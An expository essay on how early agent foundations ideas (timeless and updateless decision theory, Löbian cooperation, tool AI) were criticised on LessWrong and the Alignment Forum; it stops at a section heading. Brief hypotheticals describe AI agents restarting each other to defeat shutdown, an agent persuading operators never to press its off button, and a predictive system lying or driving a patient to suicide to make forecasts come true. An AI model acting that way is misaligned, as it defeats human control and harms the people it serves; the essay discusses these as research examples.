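# How early theoretical alignment ideas are criticised and filtered on online forums

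## Agent foundations and the forums where it is discussed

Agent foundations is a branch of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers look for mathematical and conceptual accounts of how idealised agents reason, decide and hold goals, in the hope of making advanced AI safe. Their questions include what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not yet had time to prove or refute, and how an agent could have grounds to trust a more capable successor whose choices it cannot predict.

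The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein, divides the institute's problems into three groups. The largest, "highly reliable agent designs", covers how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how it can reason about agents cleverer than itself. The other two groups are designs that tolerate their makers' errors and the specification of values. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, MIRI at first used the name for all three groups. Most of its effort went into the first, however, and many people now use the name only for that kind of theory.

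Little of this work went through journals at first, partly because of its standing in universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Many early users of MIRI's own forum were also used to circulating half-finished mathematics among people who already knew the background. They had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory, or had written posts on the blog LessWrong, according to the forum's 2015 greeting, *Welcome new contributors*.

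Later testimony suggests that the habit persisted. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave for avoiding machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to was already a colleague, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. A researcher two years into full-time alignment work commented on *Publish or perish*, a post in favour of academic publication, that they had written no peer-reviewed papers on the subject and that the decision was "not even a close call". These remarks concern alignment in general and come years after the first decision theory posts, so they are indirect evidence about how the habit began. MIRI also wrote papers, and Nate Soares, who became its director in 2015, counted forum posts among the institute's measures of success, along with papers written and papers published.

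### Three venues

LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 as an offshoot of another group blog, Overcoming Bias. Its readers discussed decision theory alongside whatever else interested them, and academics who were referred to the site wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter next to the mathematics.

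In March 2015 MIRI opened a narrower site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) describes it as a place for technical discussion of the problems in the institute's agenda and similar problems. The organisers modelled its moderation and system of tiers on MathOverflow, where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. Newcomers began by submitting links to work published elsewhere, which full contributors could then read.

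The AI Alignment Forum replaced that site on 29 October 2018. The team that runs LessWrong built it, and it has a wider scope, covering machine learning research on alignment as well as theory. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explains that the team imported everything from the old forum and closely integrated the new one with LessWrong. Every post or comment on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply.

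The founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that the internet had made a forum more promising because it could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review. The site's later guide, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), repeats this argument and attributes the advantage to immediate publication, easy sharing by link, and "distributed rating of quality", which it equates with peer review.

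The claim about speed is hard to dispute. A post can draw its first objection within an hour, whereas even the fastest conferences take about three months, by the estimate that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave to Transformer. The claim about comprehensiveness is more doubtful. Peer review ordinarily means assessment by experts whom an editor or funder has chosen, and a forum has no editor to choose them. In its first three years, the Alignment Forum accumulated about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or four to five comments a post, including authors' own replies but not comments that stayed on LessWrong. At that rate, some posts get thorough scrutiny and others must get almost none. *An alignment journal*, a more recent plan for a journal with paid reviewers, is based on the premise that reviewers' attention is the scarce resource.

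### What happens to a post

*From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discuss AI risk, describes how anyone can register and publish on the site, though moderators review each newcomer's first contribution. This review selects for seriousness and a reasonable fit with the site's standards, but does not test whether a theorem is true.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down as soon as they appear, and the resulting score, called karma, determines how visible each item is. Votes from users with higher standing count for more. Content on the Alignment Forum also has a second score based only on votes from people with standing on that forum. Karma selects for what regular readers enjoyed, agreed with or thought important. Readers can vote for a post without checking its proof, and a correct but laborious derivation may score badly because few people finish reading it.

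The next filter is the comments, which depend on volunteers. Nobody has to read a given post, and a commenter who spots a gap has no duty to follow it up. This favours work that somebody competent happens to find interesting, and objections that fit into a few paragraphs. Transformer credits both forums with detailed, good-faith and quick discussion that is rare in traditional venues. A commenter under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a proposal to try out reviews of alignment research, was less positive, writing that comments on the two sites did not seem very good at engaging with the details of posts, and that the typical commenter knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper. They may both be right, since commenters can argue at length about whether an idea is the right one without checking the algebra. The complaint about details also applies to posts of pure theory, although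 the one about machine learning hardly does.

Promotion to the Alignment Forum is the most selective filter. Between 50 and 100 members can post there without review, and each can also promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly. The administrators decide within three days and give at least one sentence of explanation if they refuse. Meanwhile, the submission appears on LessWrong, where they can see how readers respond. According to the guide, a post that several members are already discussing is probably a good fit. A refused post therefore stays public but reaches a smaller audience.

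Membership of the Alignment Forum is hard to get. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, and an offer is likely only after several existing members are "excited to see your work". In a thread under the post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the site's team explained that they do not answer applications but consult them when they next send out invitations. This system favours work relevant to what established researchers already care about, and its designers accept that it will miss some good work in order to keep noise low.

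In 2018 those tastes favoured theory. The team asked 34 people invited to the trial version how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). New theoretical research of the sort that MIRI produced scored highest, at 4.4, just ahead of machine learning research on alignment at 4.2. Formal work with only a doubtful connection to alignment still scored 3.5. The sample was small and the team had picked it, but it was close to the population that would do the filtering. Researchers posting about agent foundations could expect these readers to consider the subject worth their time.

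The last step comes about a year later, in the annual Review that LessWrong has held since 2019. Users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write assessments of them and vote on which have held up best. By then, posts have lost the advantage of novelty, so the Review selects for those that people remember and still use. It also lets critics raise objections and authors say if they have changed their minds. It is less clear whether the Review catches technical errors. The commenter who doubted the forums' grasp of detail also predicted, without much confidence, that extending the Review to the Alignment Forum would have the same weakness.

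### The people who do the judging

At every stage, the people judging the ideas know one another's work and often know one another. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is an outside study of how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. It uses the concept of "epistemic culture", the shared ways in which a group produces and accepts knowledge. The work began in 2022. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, the lead author recalls that the team took as its starting point the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. She also mentions interviews with people in the field.

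The study covers four activities: online community-building through web forums and career advice, the forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Its main finding is that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, now form a single community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.) According to the study, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student finds the forums, takes up the questions discussed there, gets a job in the field and goes back to the forums for new research. In the interview, Ahmed says people post work without peer review and build on one another's ideas very quickly, out of a sense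 of urgency.

Ahmed and colleagues classify the forums as community-building, separate from research. In agent foundations the two are hard to separate, because the forum post is often the publication and the comment thread is its review. This strengthens their point about a closed loop, since recruitment, publication and review all happen in the same place. But the study describes a whole field's culture and does not follow particular arguments to see whether bad ones survive. It gives reason to expect that critics and authors will share assumptions, without showing that they let errors pass.

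Outside checking is scarce beyond forums too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. All ten were on machine learning topics, and one person did the coding. Mathematical posts have one advantage over such papers, because a competent stranger can check a proof from the text alone.

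### Kinds of objection and how to tell whether they worked

A shared outlook weakens some criticisms more than others. Suppose a post defines an agent as "stoppable" if it shuts down permanently whenever someone presses its off button, and the author claims as a theorem that two stoppable agents remain stoppable when they work side by side.

A technical objection is a claim that a stated theorem, proof or formal definition fails on its own terms. Here, a commenter might describe two agents that each restart any other agent that has shut down. Either agent would stay off if it were alone when someone pressed its button, but together they restart each other, so the theorem is false. This is a counterexample, a specific case in which a general claim fails, and it holds regardless of what anyone thinks about the future of AI.

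A critic making a philosophical objection accepts that the definition is consistent but denies that it captures the intended concept or norm. For example, the critic might point out that an agent that talks its operators out of ever pressing the button still counts as stoppable, though nobody would call that accepting human control. The author can reply that the definition was only meant to cover what happens after the button is pressed, and the dispute may have no agreed resolution.

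Critics can also ask why the problem matters, or how solving it would make AI safer, without disputing the theorem or the concept. For example, they might ask why anyone who builds real systems should care about pairs of imaginary agents with buttons. A like-minded community is least likely to ask itself this kind of question.

The author may respond with a repair, which changes the proof or definition but keeps the same question. For example, the author might add the condition that neither agent may restart the other, then prove the theorem again. The author may instead change direction, either by abandoning the work or by moving to a different question, core definition or method, such as dropping the button and studying how agents persuade their operators.

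One can judge whether an objection caused such a change by checking whether the author said it did, whether the author's next work differed, and whether there is another possible cause, such as a new job, the end of a grant or somebody else's result. A case fails this test if the author publicly thanks the critic but continues the same work. It also fails if the author changes direction sharply while moving to another employer, unless the author explains the change.

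The launch of MIRI's forum in 2015 offers a small but clear example of a comment changing a text. The draft rules excluded anything "that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". In the LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research*, a commenter objected that this seemed to rule out the informal groundwork from which formal ideas come, and that it might encourage "cargo cult formalization", the outward form of mathematics without the substance. One of the organisers replied with a rewritten passage that listed welcome subjects instead. The organiser presented the edit as a response to the comment, the text changed, and no other cause is apparent. But rewording a paragraph is easy. Researchers who have invested years in a programme seldom change direction within a single thread, and by the time they do, several other things have usually had time to influence them.

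The public record is also incomplete in ways that no test can correct. The decision theory email group was closed, and many members of the Alignment Forum work in the same few organisations and can settle questions in person. When someone abandons a draft after a colleague's remark, the forums have no record of it, although the remark may have changed more than any thread did. A search of the forums will therefore miss some of the most effective objections and give too much weight to those from people who liked to argue in public.

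## 2009 to 2014: decision theory developed in comment threads

LessWrong users argued about decision theory in public before part of the discussion moved to a closed email list, and the threads from 2009 still show who objected to what. Those arguments led to updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it saw any evidence, even after learning that the plan will cost it money.

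Decision theory asks which action a rational agent should choose. The puzzle behind most of the threads is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A reliable predictor, whom LessWrong users call Omega, offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause. Omega has already filled the boxes, so the agent takes both and typically leaves with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its action as evidence of what Omega predicted, so it takes only the second box and gets the million. But evidential decision theory leads to odd choices elsewhere. If a gene caused both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself were harmless,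 an evidential agent would still give up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it had the gene.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code would soon abandon causal decision theory, because it would foresee losing money in cases like Newcomb's problem. He wanted a theory that an agent would have no reason to replace, and he called this property reflective consistency. In July 2009, he wrote in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* that his "timeless decision theory" had this property for Newcomb's problem and two similar cases, and asked for help with several that it could not handle. He had not published the theory itself. He said that would take a long series of posts and was not a priority unless somebody let him write it as a PhD thesis.

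Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early proposal for digital money, replied that nobody could extend a theory they had not seen. He compared the request to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Dai also pointed out that social choice theory already had a literature on one of the unsolved cases. In that case, selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and every winning coalition can be outbid.

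On 19 August, Yudkowsky relented and posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He opened it with a complaint from Dai, who asked why Yudkowsky had not said earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the output of a known calculation. Suppose calculators on Mars and Venus are both working out 123 × 456. You know exactly how both are set up, so on a standard causal diagram, learning about one should tell you nothing more about the other. Yet if you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you know what the Venus one shows. Yudkowsky concluded that the diagram needs an extra node for the result of the abstract calculation, with both displays depending on it.

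He then treated an agent's decision as a node of this kind. The agent should choose as though it controlled the output of its own computation everywhere that computation runs. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction and the agent's choice both depend on the same node. Setting the node to "take one box" fills the second box, and setting it to "take both" leaves that box empty, so a timeless agent takes one box.

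Dai soon had a counterexample based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Dai's version, they get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Omega asks you to submit a program to play against programs that run timeless decision theory. Each of these has the information that its opponent is equally likely to be your program or another timeless one. Suppose you submit a causal program, which always defects because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. A timeless program's expected score is then 2.5 if it cooperates (5 half the time and 0 the other half), but only 1 if it defects, since any other timeless program would defect too. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you had submitted a timeless program, every program would have cooperated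 and yours would have got 5. So even a timeless agent would submit a causal program, which suggests that timeless decision theory is not reflectively consistent.

This objection was technical and did not change the theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed consistency only for problems in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides. Here the opponents reacted to the algorithm behind the decision. His post had already stated the payoff condition, so the defence was fair, but the condition excluded a large class of games between programs.

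The calls for publication had more effect than the counterexample. They were requests for access to the theory, not claims that it was wrong or pointless, yet Yudkowsky said one of them had prompted him to write. That December, a commenter under *What's the difference between an real artist and a poseur?* still called his unwritten ideas "vaporware", and Yudkowsky answered that Dai and others had understood the theory well enough. His full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, followed in 2010.

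### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted to the site in March 2009, describes one of the cases Yudkowsky could not solve. Omega, which is honest and predicts you correctly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega is asking for the $100, and you will never meet it again.

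Most theories tell an agent to update its probabilities when it learns something new and then pick the action that looks best. After hearing "tails", an updating agent gives tails a probability of 1. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. Omega would have foreseen this, so the agent would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads.

An agent that chooses a policy in advance compares its options using the probabilities from before the toss. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. The agent therefore adopts the policy of paying, and it pays on tails even though it now knows it will get nothing back for its $100.

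Someone who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract that fined them $1,000 for refusing to pay, which would make paying better even for an updating agent. Nesov ruled this out by specifying that you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, posted that July, a user called the reaction the biggest "hornet's nest" they had ever seen on LessWrong.

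Some commenters just repeated that the coin had already landed. Another introduced "No-mega", an equally honest being that gives you $10,000 if you are the sort of person who would refuse Omega. They argued that if one imaginary being can reward paying, another can reward refusing, so there is no reason to prepare for the first. Nesov answered that the policy is to pay only in the situation he described, not to hand over money in general. Years later, another commenter worked out the trade-off for an agent that might meet either being. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega, then with Nesov's amounts the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better if p is below about a third.

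The No-mega commenter accepted Nesov's arithmetic but objected on philosophical grounds that a reward for having a certain disposition cannot show which action is rational. Nesov did not change his problem, but the replies made it clearer that the right policy depends on which beings an agent expects to meet.

The problem itself exposed a more serious weakness in timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky was sure that a reflectively consistent agent would pay, but he admitted that he had no general theory that implied this. A timeless agent refuses because it takes into account everything it knows, including how the coin fell. He wanted a way to decide "as if" he did not know how it fell, but could not formalise one.

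### Wei Dai's proposal

Dai offered a formalisation in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, six days before *Ingredients* appeared. Dai opened by saying there was little hope of Yudkowsky publishing any time soon, and had therefore combined ideas from the forum with a few new ones.

In this proposal an agent is a program, S, that takes an input X, containing everything it remembers and observes, and returns an output Y. Possible worlds are also programs, some of which run S, and the agent has preferences about how they all turn out. For each possible Y, it estimates how the worlds would run if S returned Y on input X, then picks the output with the highest expected utility. It never rules out worlds that conflict with X. A world that never gives S that input, and does not depend on its answer in any other way, adds the same amount to every option's expected utility and so does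 not affect the choice.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends up with $0 if it loses the toss and $10,100 if it wins, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, and the agent still finds it after learning that it has lost, because its calculation includes the world in which it won. In a second example, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn, which showed that the same procedure reproduces ordinary learning from evidence when such learning is useful.

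In the comments, Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on possibly having solved one of his open problems, but described a consequence that he found "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". In his example, a coin is flipped. On tails, you wake up in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and an astronomical number of copies wake up in green ones. If you see red and think of yourself as a random pick from all the copies, tails is almost certain, but Dai's agent would act as though the odds were still even. Yudkowsky raised this philosophical objection but accepted the consequence. He reasoned that an agent that expected counterfactual muggings would rewrite itself to behave this way, and nobody had found a simpler algorithm that did the same.

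The commenters then discussed who deserved the credit. Yudkowsky had attributed the problem to *Good and Real*, a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. Dai corrected him, saying that both the problem and the idea of not updating were Nesov's, and claimed credit only for understanding Nesov and putting the solution more clearly. Nesov agreed that he had been saying this for months but didn't think it was very new, since it applied standard expected-value reasoning to a whole strategy. Drescher himself commented that he had described a similar scenario in the book, but that Nesov's was cleaner.

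Dai told Nesov that readers almost needed to have had his ideas already to follow them, and advised him to write longer posts explaining why an idea was worth the effort. For months the central idea had been scattered across comments and had little effect. It caught on within days after Dai wrote it up with worked examples, which suggests that readers were filtering ideas by how readably they were presented before anyone could judge the content.

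Dai was also the theory's most persistent critic. Dai complained that Nesov and Yudkowsky talked confidently about agents exploiting logical connections between their decisions when nobody knew how to assign a probability to an unproved mathematical statement. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no formal theory of this. Dai then described two similar agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in turn, where the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. Once the second agent has calculated the first's move, no uncertainty is left to connect their choices, so it defects. The first agent anticipates this and defects too. Dai added the case to a "pile of unsolved problems".

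Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* records that in February 2010 Dai fixed a "bug" by having the agent choose a complete policy, a table of outputs for every input, instead of choosing the output for each input separately. Suppose that two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, win a prize only if one says "A" and the other says "B". An agent that considers only its own label has no reason to prefer either letter, but one that compares whole tables can pick "1 says A, 2 says B", which both copies will follow.

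By this time some of the work had moved to the email list. In April 2010, Drescher used the list to propose a problem similar to Dai's computing-power problem, in which an agent playing Newcomb's game is powerful enough to simulate the predictor. According to Timelines Wiki, the problem did not appear on LessWrong until May 2011, so most of the site's readers could not comment on it for over a year.

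### Proof-based agents and spurious counterfactuals

Dai's agent relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to work out what would follow from each output. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted as cousin_it, replaced that intuition with a search for proofs. He emailed the idea to the list, then posted it as a comment, and at readers' request expanded it into *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). The world and the agent are both deterministic programs. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, the world returns utility u", and takes the action with the highest proven utility. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove that taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000.

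The difficulty is that in formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If an agent is going to take both boxes, then "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take one box, Santa appears". These statements are called spurious counterfactuals because they are true only because the agent doesn't take one box. If the agent finds a proof of one before it finds the sensible proof, it may avoid the better action, which makes the spurious statement true.

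Benja Fallenstein, later a MIRI researcher, was the first to notice this, according to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Nesov and another user asked for a formal version, which Slepnev supplied in that post. It depends on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it can prove φ itself. This is surprising because the premise sounds harmless, yet the system can prove it only for statements that it can already prove.

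In Slepnev's example, action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays $10. A search program gives the agent a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the statement "action 1 gives exactly $5, and any other action gives at most $5". The search program looks for a proof of X. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1 and gets $5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because the agent takes no other action. So if X is provable, X is true, and the system can prove this implication. Löb's theorem then implies that X is provable. The search program finds a valid proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets $5 instead of $10.

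Fallenstein's technical objection led to a repair. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the agent an oracle that can tell whether any statement is provable, and adds a rule that he called "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. Suppose the system could prove both that one-boxing gives $42 and that it gives $1,000,000. It could then prove that the agent does not one-box. The rule would make the agent one-box, so the system would have proved something false. As long as the system proves only truths, each action therefore has a single provable payoff, and the agent can compare the payoffs safely. Nesov commented that he had worked out the rule that April and had recently suggested combining it with the oracle, which Slepnev confirmed.

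Strangers in the thread also checked the details closely. Slepnev had written that a broken prediction would make the system "inconsistent". A reader named Misha pointed out that it would only be "unsound", because the system would have proved a falsehood without necessarily contradicting itself. Slepnev struck out the word and thanked Misha in the text. Another commenter suggested two other ways of telling serious counterfactuals from silly ones, one of which was to compare the lengths of their proofs. Slepnev replied that people on the email list had already proposed both, and that anyone could defeat the proof-length test by adjusting the formal system to make the wrong proofs shorter.

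MIRI later published the philosophical objection that playing chicken sabotages an agent's self-knowledge, and that the agent might well delete the rule if it could edit its code. Later versions that used a logic designed for reasoning about provability omitted the rule.

### From forum proofs to robust cooperation

Slepnev had already used Löb's theorem to reach a more welcome result. In July 2010 he posted *AI cooperation in practice*, a proof that two programs able to read each other's source code could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. He warned that it was "probably wrong or incomplete". Readers worked through it, and he thanked them for checking. In 2012 he wrote a more formal draft, *loebian cooperation version 2*, and in June 2013 a LessWrong post, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, announced a paper that grew out of it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues,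 including Yudkowsky, followed with a workshop version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014).

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but two CliqueBots with trivial differences in their code will defect against each other. Simulating the opponent is no better, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

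Slepnev's program, now called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome when two FairBots meet is far from obvious, because each one's move seems to depend on the other's.

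Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument runs as follows:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. Anyone can confirm this by reading the two programs, and Peano arithmetic can prove it.
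4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof led the agent to settle for the $5. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could gain by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the stronger system to cooperate with FairBot, which defects against a program that always defects only because Peano arithmetic contains no proof that the program will cooperate. Peano arithmetic cannot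 prove that it lacks such a proof.

The paper anticipated the philosophical objection that exploiting a trusting opponent is nothing to be proud of. Its reply was that a cold virus could count as an unconditional cooperator, since it does not mutate into something worse, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

Practical tournaments have been cruder. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program whose text contained a particular string signalling cooperation.

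### Precedents in academic work

In 2012, between his first proof and the paper, Slepnev told LessWrong that academics had been studying such programs for years. He had learned this while looking for something else. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had published on "program equilibrium" in 2004, and a 2009 paper by Lance Fortnow contained an analogue of one of Fallenstein's ideas. Slepnev had searched the literature before, but with the wrong keywords, and Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, had searched at Slepnev's request and found nothing.

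Slepnev wrote that the episode had given him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia". As far as he knew, academics had not discovered cooperation through Löb's theorem or the formal models of updateless decision theory, but he admitted he could easily be wrong. Some commenters blamed the site's low opinion of academics partly on Yudkowsky. Another, who had just skimmed hundreds of psychology papers, said academics were generally incompetent, but no more so than anyone else.

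The discovery concerned priority and did not affect Slepnev's proofs. It influenced the later paper, which kept the same question and method but has "program equilibrium" in its title and surveys the academic work near its start. Forum readers had checked the 2010 proof quickly, but in two years none of them had told Slepnev about the literature. Academics had also missed earlier work. LaVictoire and colleagues traced CliqueBot to two independent papers from the 1980s, one with a program in BASIC and the other with a formula from recursion theory, and noted that Tennenholtz had reproduced the result.

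Counterfactual mugging also predated Nesov's post. A commenter there later found that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described the same problem on his blog in 2007, crediting it to Joshua Von Korff.

The argument resumed in the 2020s, after Dai remarked that academics had neither taken up nor rediscovered Dai's ideas. A commenter replied that philosophers already had similar theories. In 1990, Edward McClennen had defended "resolute choice", in which an agent sticks to its earlier plan, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers it in an introductory article. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" (2010) is even closer to Dai's ideas, because its agent follows the plan that is best according to its initial beliefs. Another reader asked how big LessWrong's blind spots were if academics had them too.

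Dai accepted that Meacham's theory also had agents refuse to update, but pointed out that it had appeared after the 2009 post. It also lacked the other half of the proposal, in which an agent chooses the output of an abstract computation wherever that computation runs. MIRI researchers had later published a similar theory, functional decision theory, and the reviewers had not told them to use an existing name. On this evidence, the separate ideas had clear precursors and the combination was probably new.

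The commenter who had cited McClennen and Meacham also thought that updateless decision theory had never been rigorous enough for academics to engage with, and had yet to see a good argument for paying Omega the $100. Dai largely agreed that the theory lacked rigour. The early excitement had faded as problems without clear fixes accumulated, and Dai now regarded the theory as a promising direction for research. Dai was no longer sure that a person should pay, but was more confident that people should build AIs that would.

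## 2012 to 2017: funders ask what the mathematics is for

Most of the people who argued about updateless agents already thought the subject was worth their time. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had influence over donors as co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told LessWrong readers that it might not be. People had kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI the following year. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute and argued that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating.

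### Karnofsky's critique and tool AI

The Institute wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI that would explain how to give a vastly intelligent machine goals that fit with human ones. The first of Karnofsky's three main objections was that the theory would not make such a machine safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai's point that in cryptography, either the security proof or the formal definition of "secure" often turns out to be wrong. Another objection was that the Institute's scenario was too specific. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming irrelevant, and he compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet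 existed.

The remaining objection, about "tool AI", drew the most detailed reply. Karnofsky described a tool as a program that calculates which action would do best on some measure, given its data, and then reports the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. An "agent" does the same calculation but carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in almost all software, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. A powerful tool could then help people study safety and make any earlier theory obsolete. Karnofsky was asking for the theorems to be motivated, because he doubted that anyone would need them, although he had found no error in them.

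Yudkowsky replied in June that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a safe agent, because "show the user a plan" is much harder to specify in mathematics than in English. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system gets credit for accurate predictions. It reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost. If the system gets credit for good outcomes instead, it may tell people falsehoods that lead them to act in ways that produce those outcomes. Yudkowsky's own philosophical objection was that a formal definition of a tool would not capture what Karnofsky meant by one.

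In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the discussion more exact by sketching a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has no plan it could report in human terms, because it considers an enormous set of programs that predict its next input, and nobody can tell which parts of those programs represent people or objects. Karnofsky said he had never meant AIXI as a promising design, but that ordinary software developers often solve similar problems with good interfaces. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a useful guide to a machine that could match a human brain. The example had settled a narrow point about AIXI, but they still disagreed about which comparisons were fair.

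Other readers found the critique hard to discuss because of its length. One user reposted the tool objection separately, as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so that it would get proper attention. Another post, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, asked how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled assuming that experts had good reasons to be unconcerned, and thinking that the distinction between tools and agents was likely one of them. He changed his view after he got to know machine learning researchers, saw how people received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard about a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He did not attribute the change to Yudkowsky's reply.

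The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that the organisation was already making comprehensive changes. In 2013 it turned to full-time technical research, which addressed Karnofsky's complaint that staff spent too much time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. But Karnofsky had credited the new leadership with trying to fix such problems, so they might have made the move without his critique.

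The two sides kept talking. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2013 meeting at which Karnofsky and two science advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, discussed strategy with MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says his next task is to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first.

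### The 2016 review

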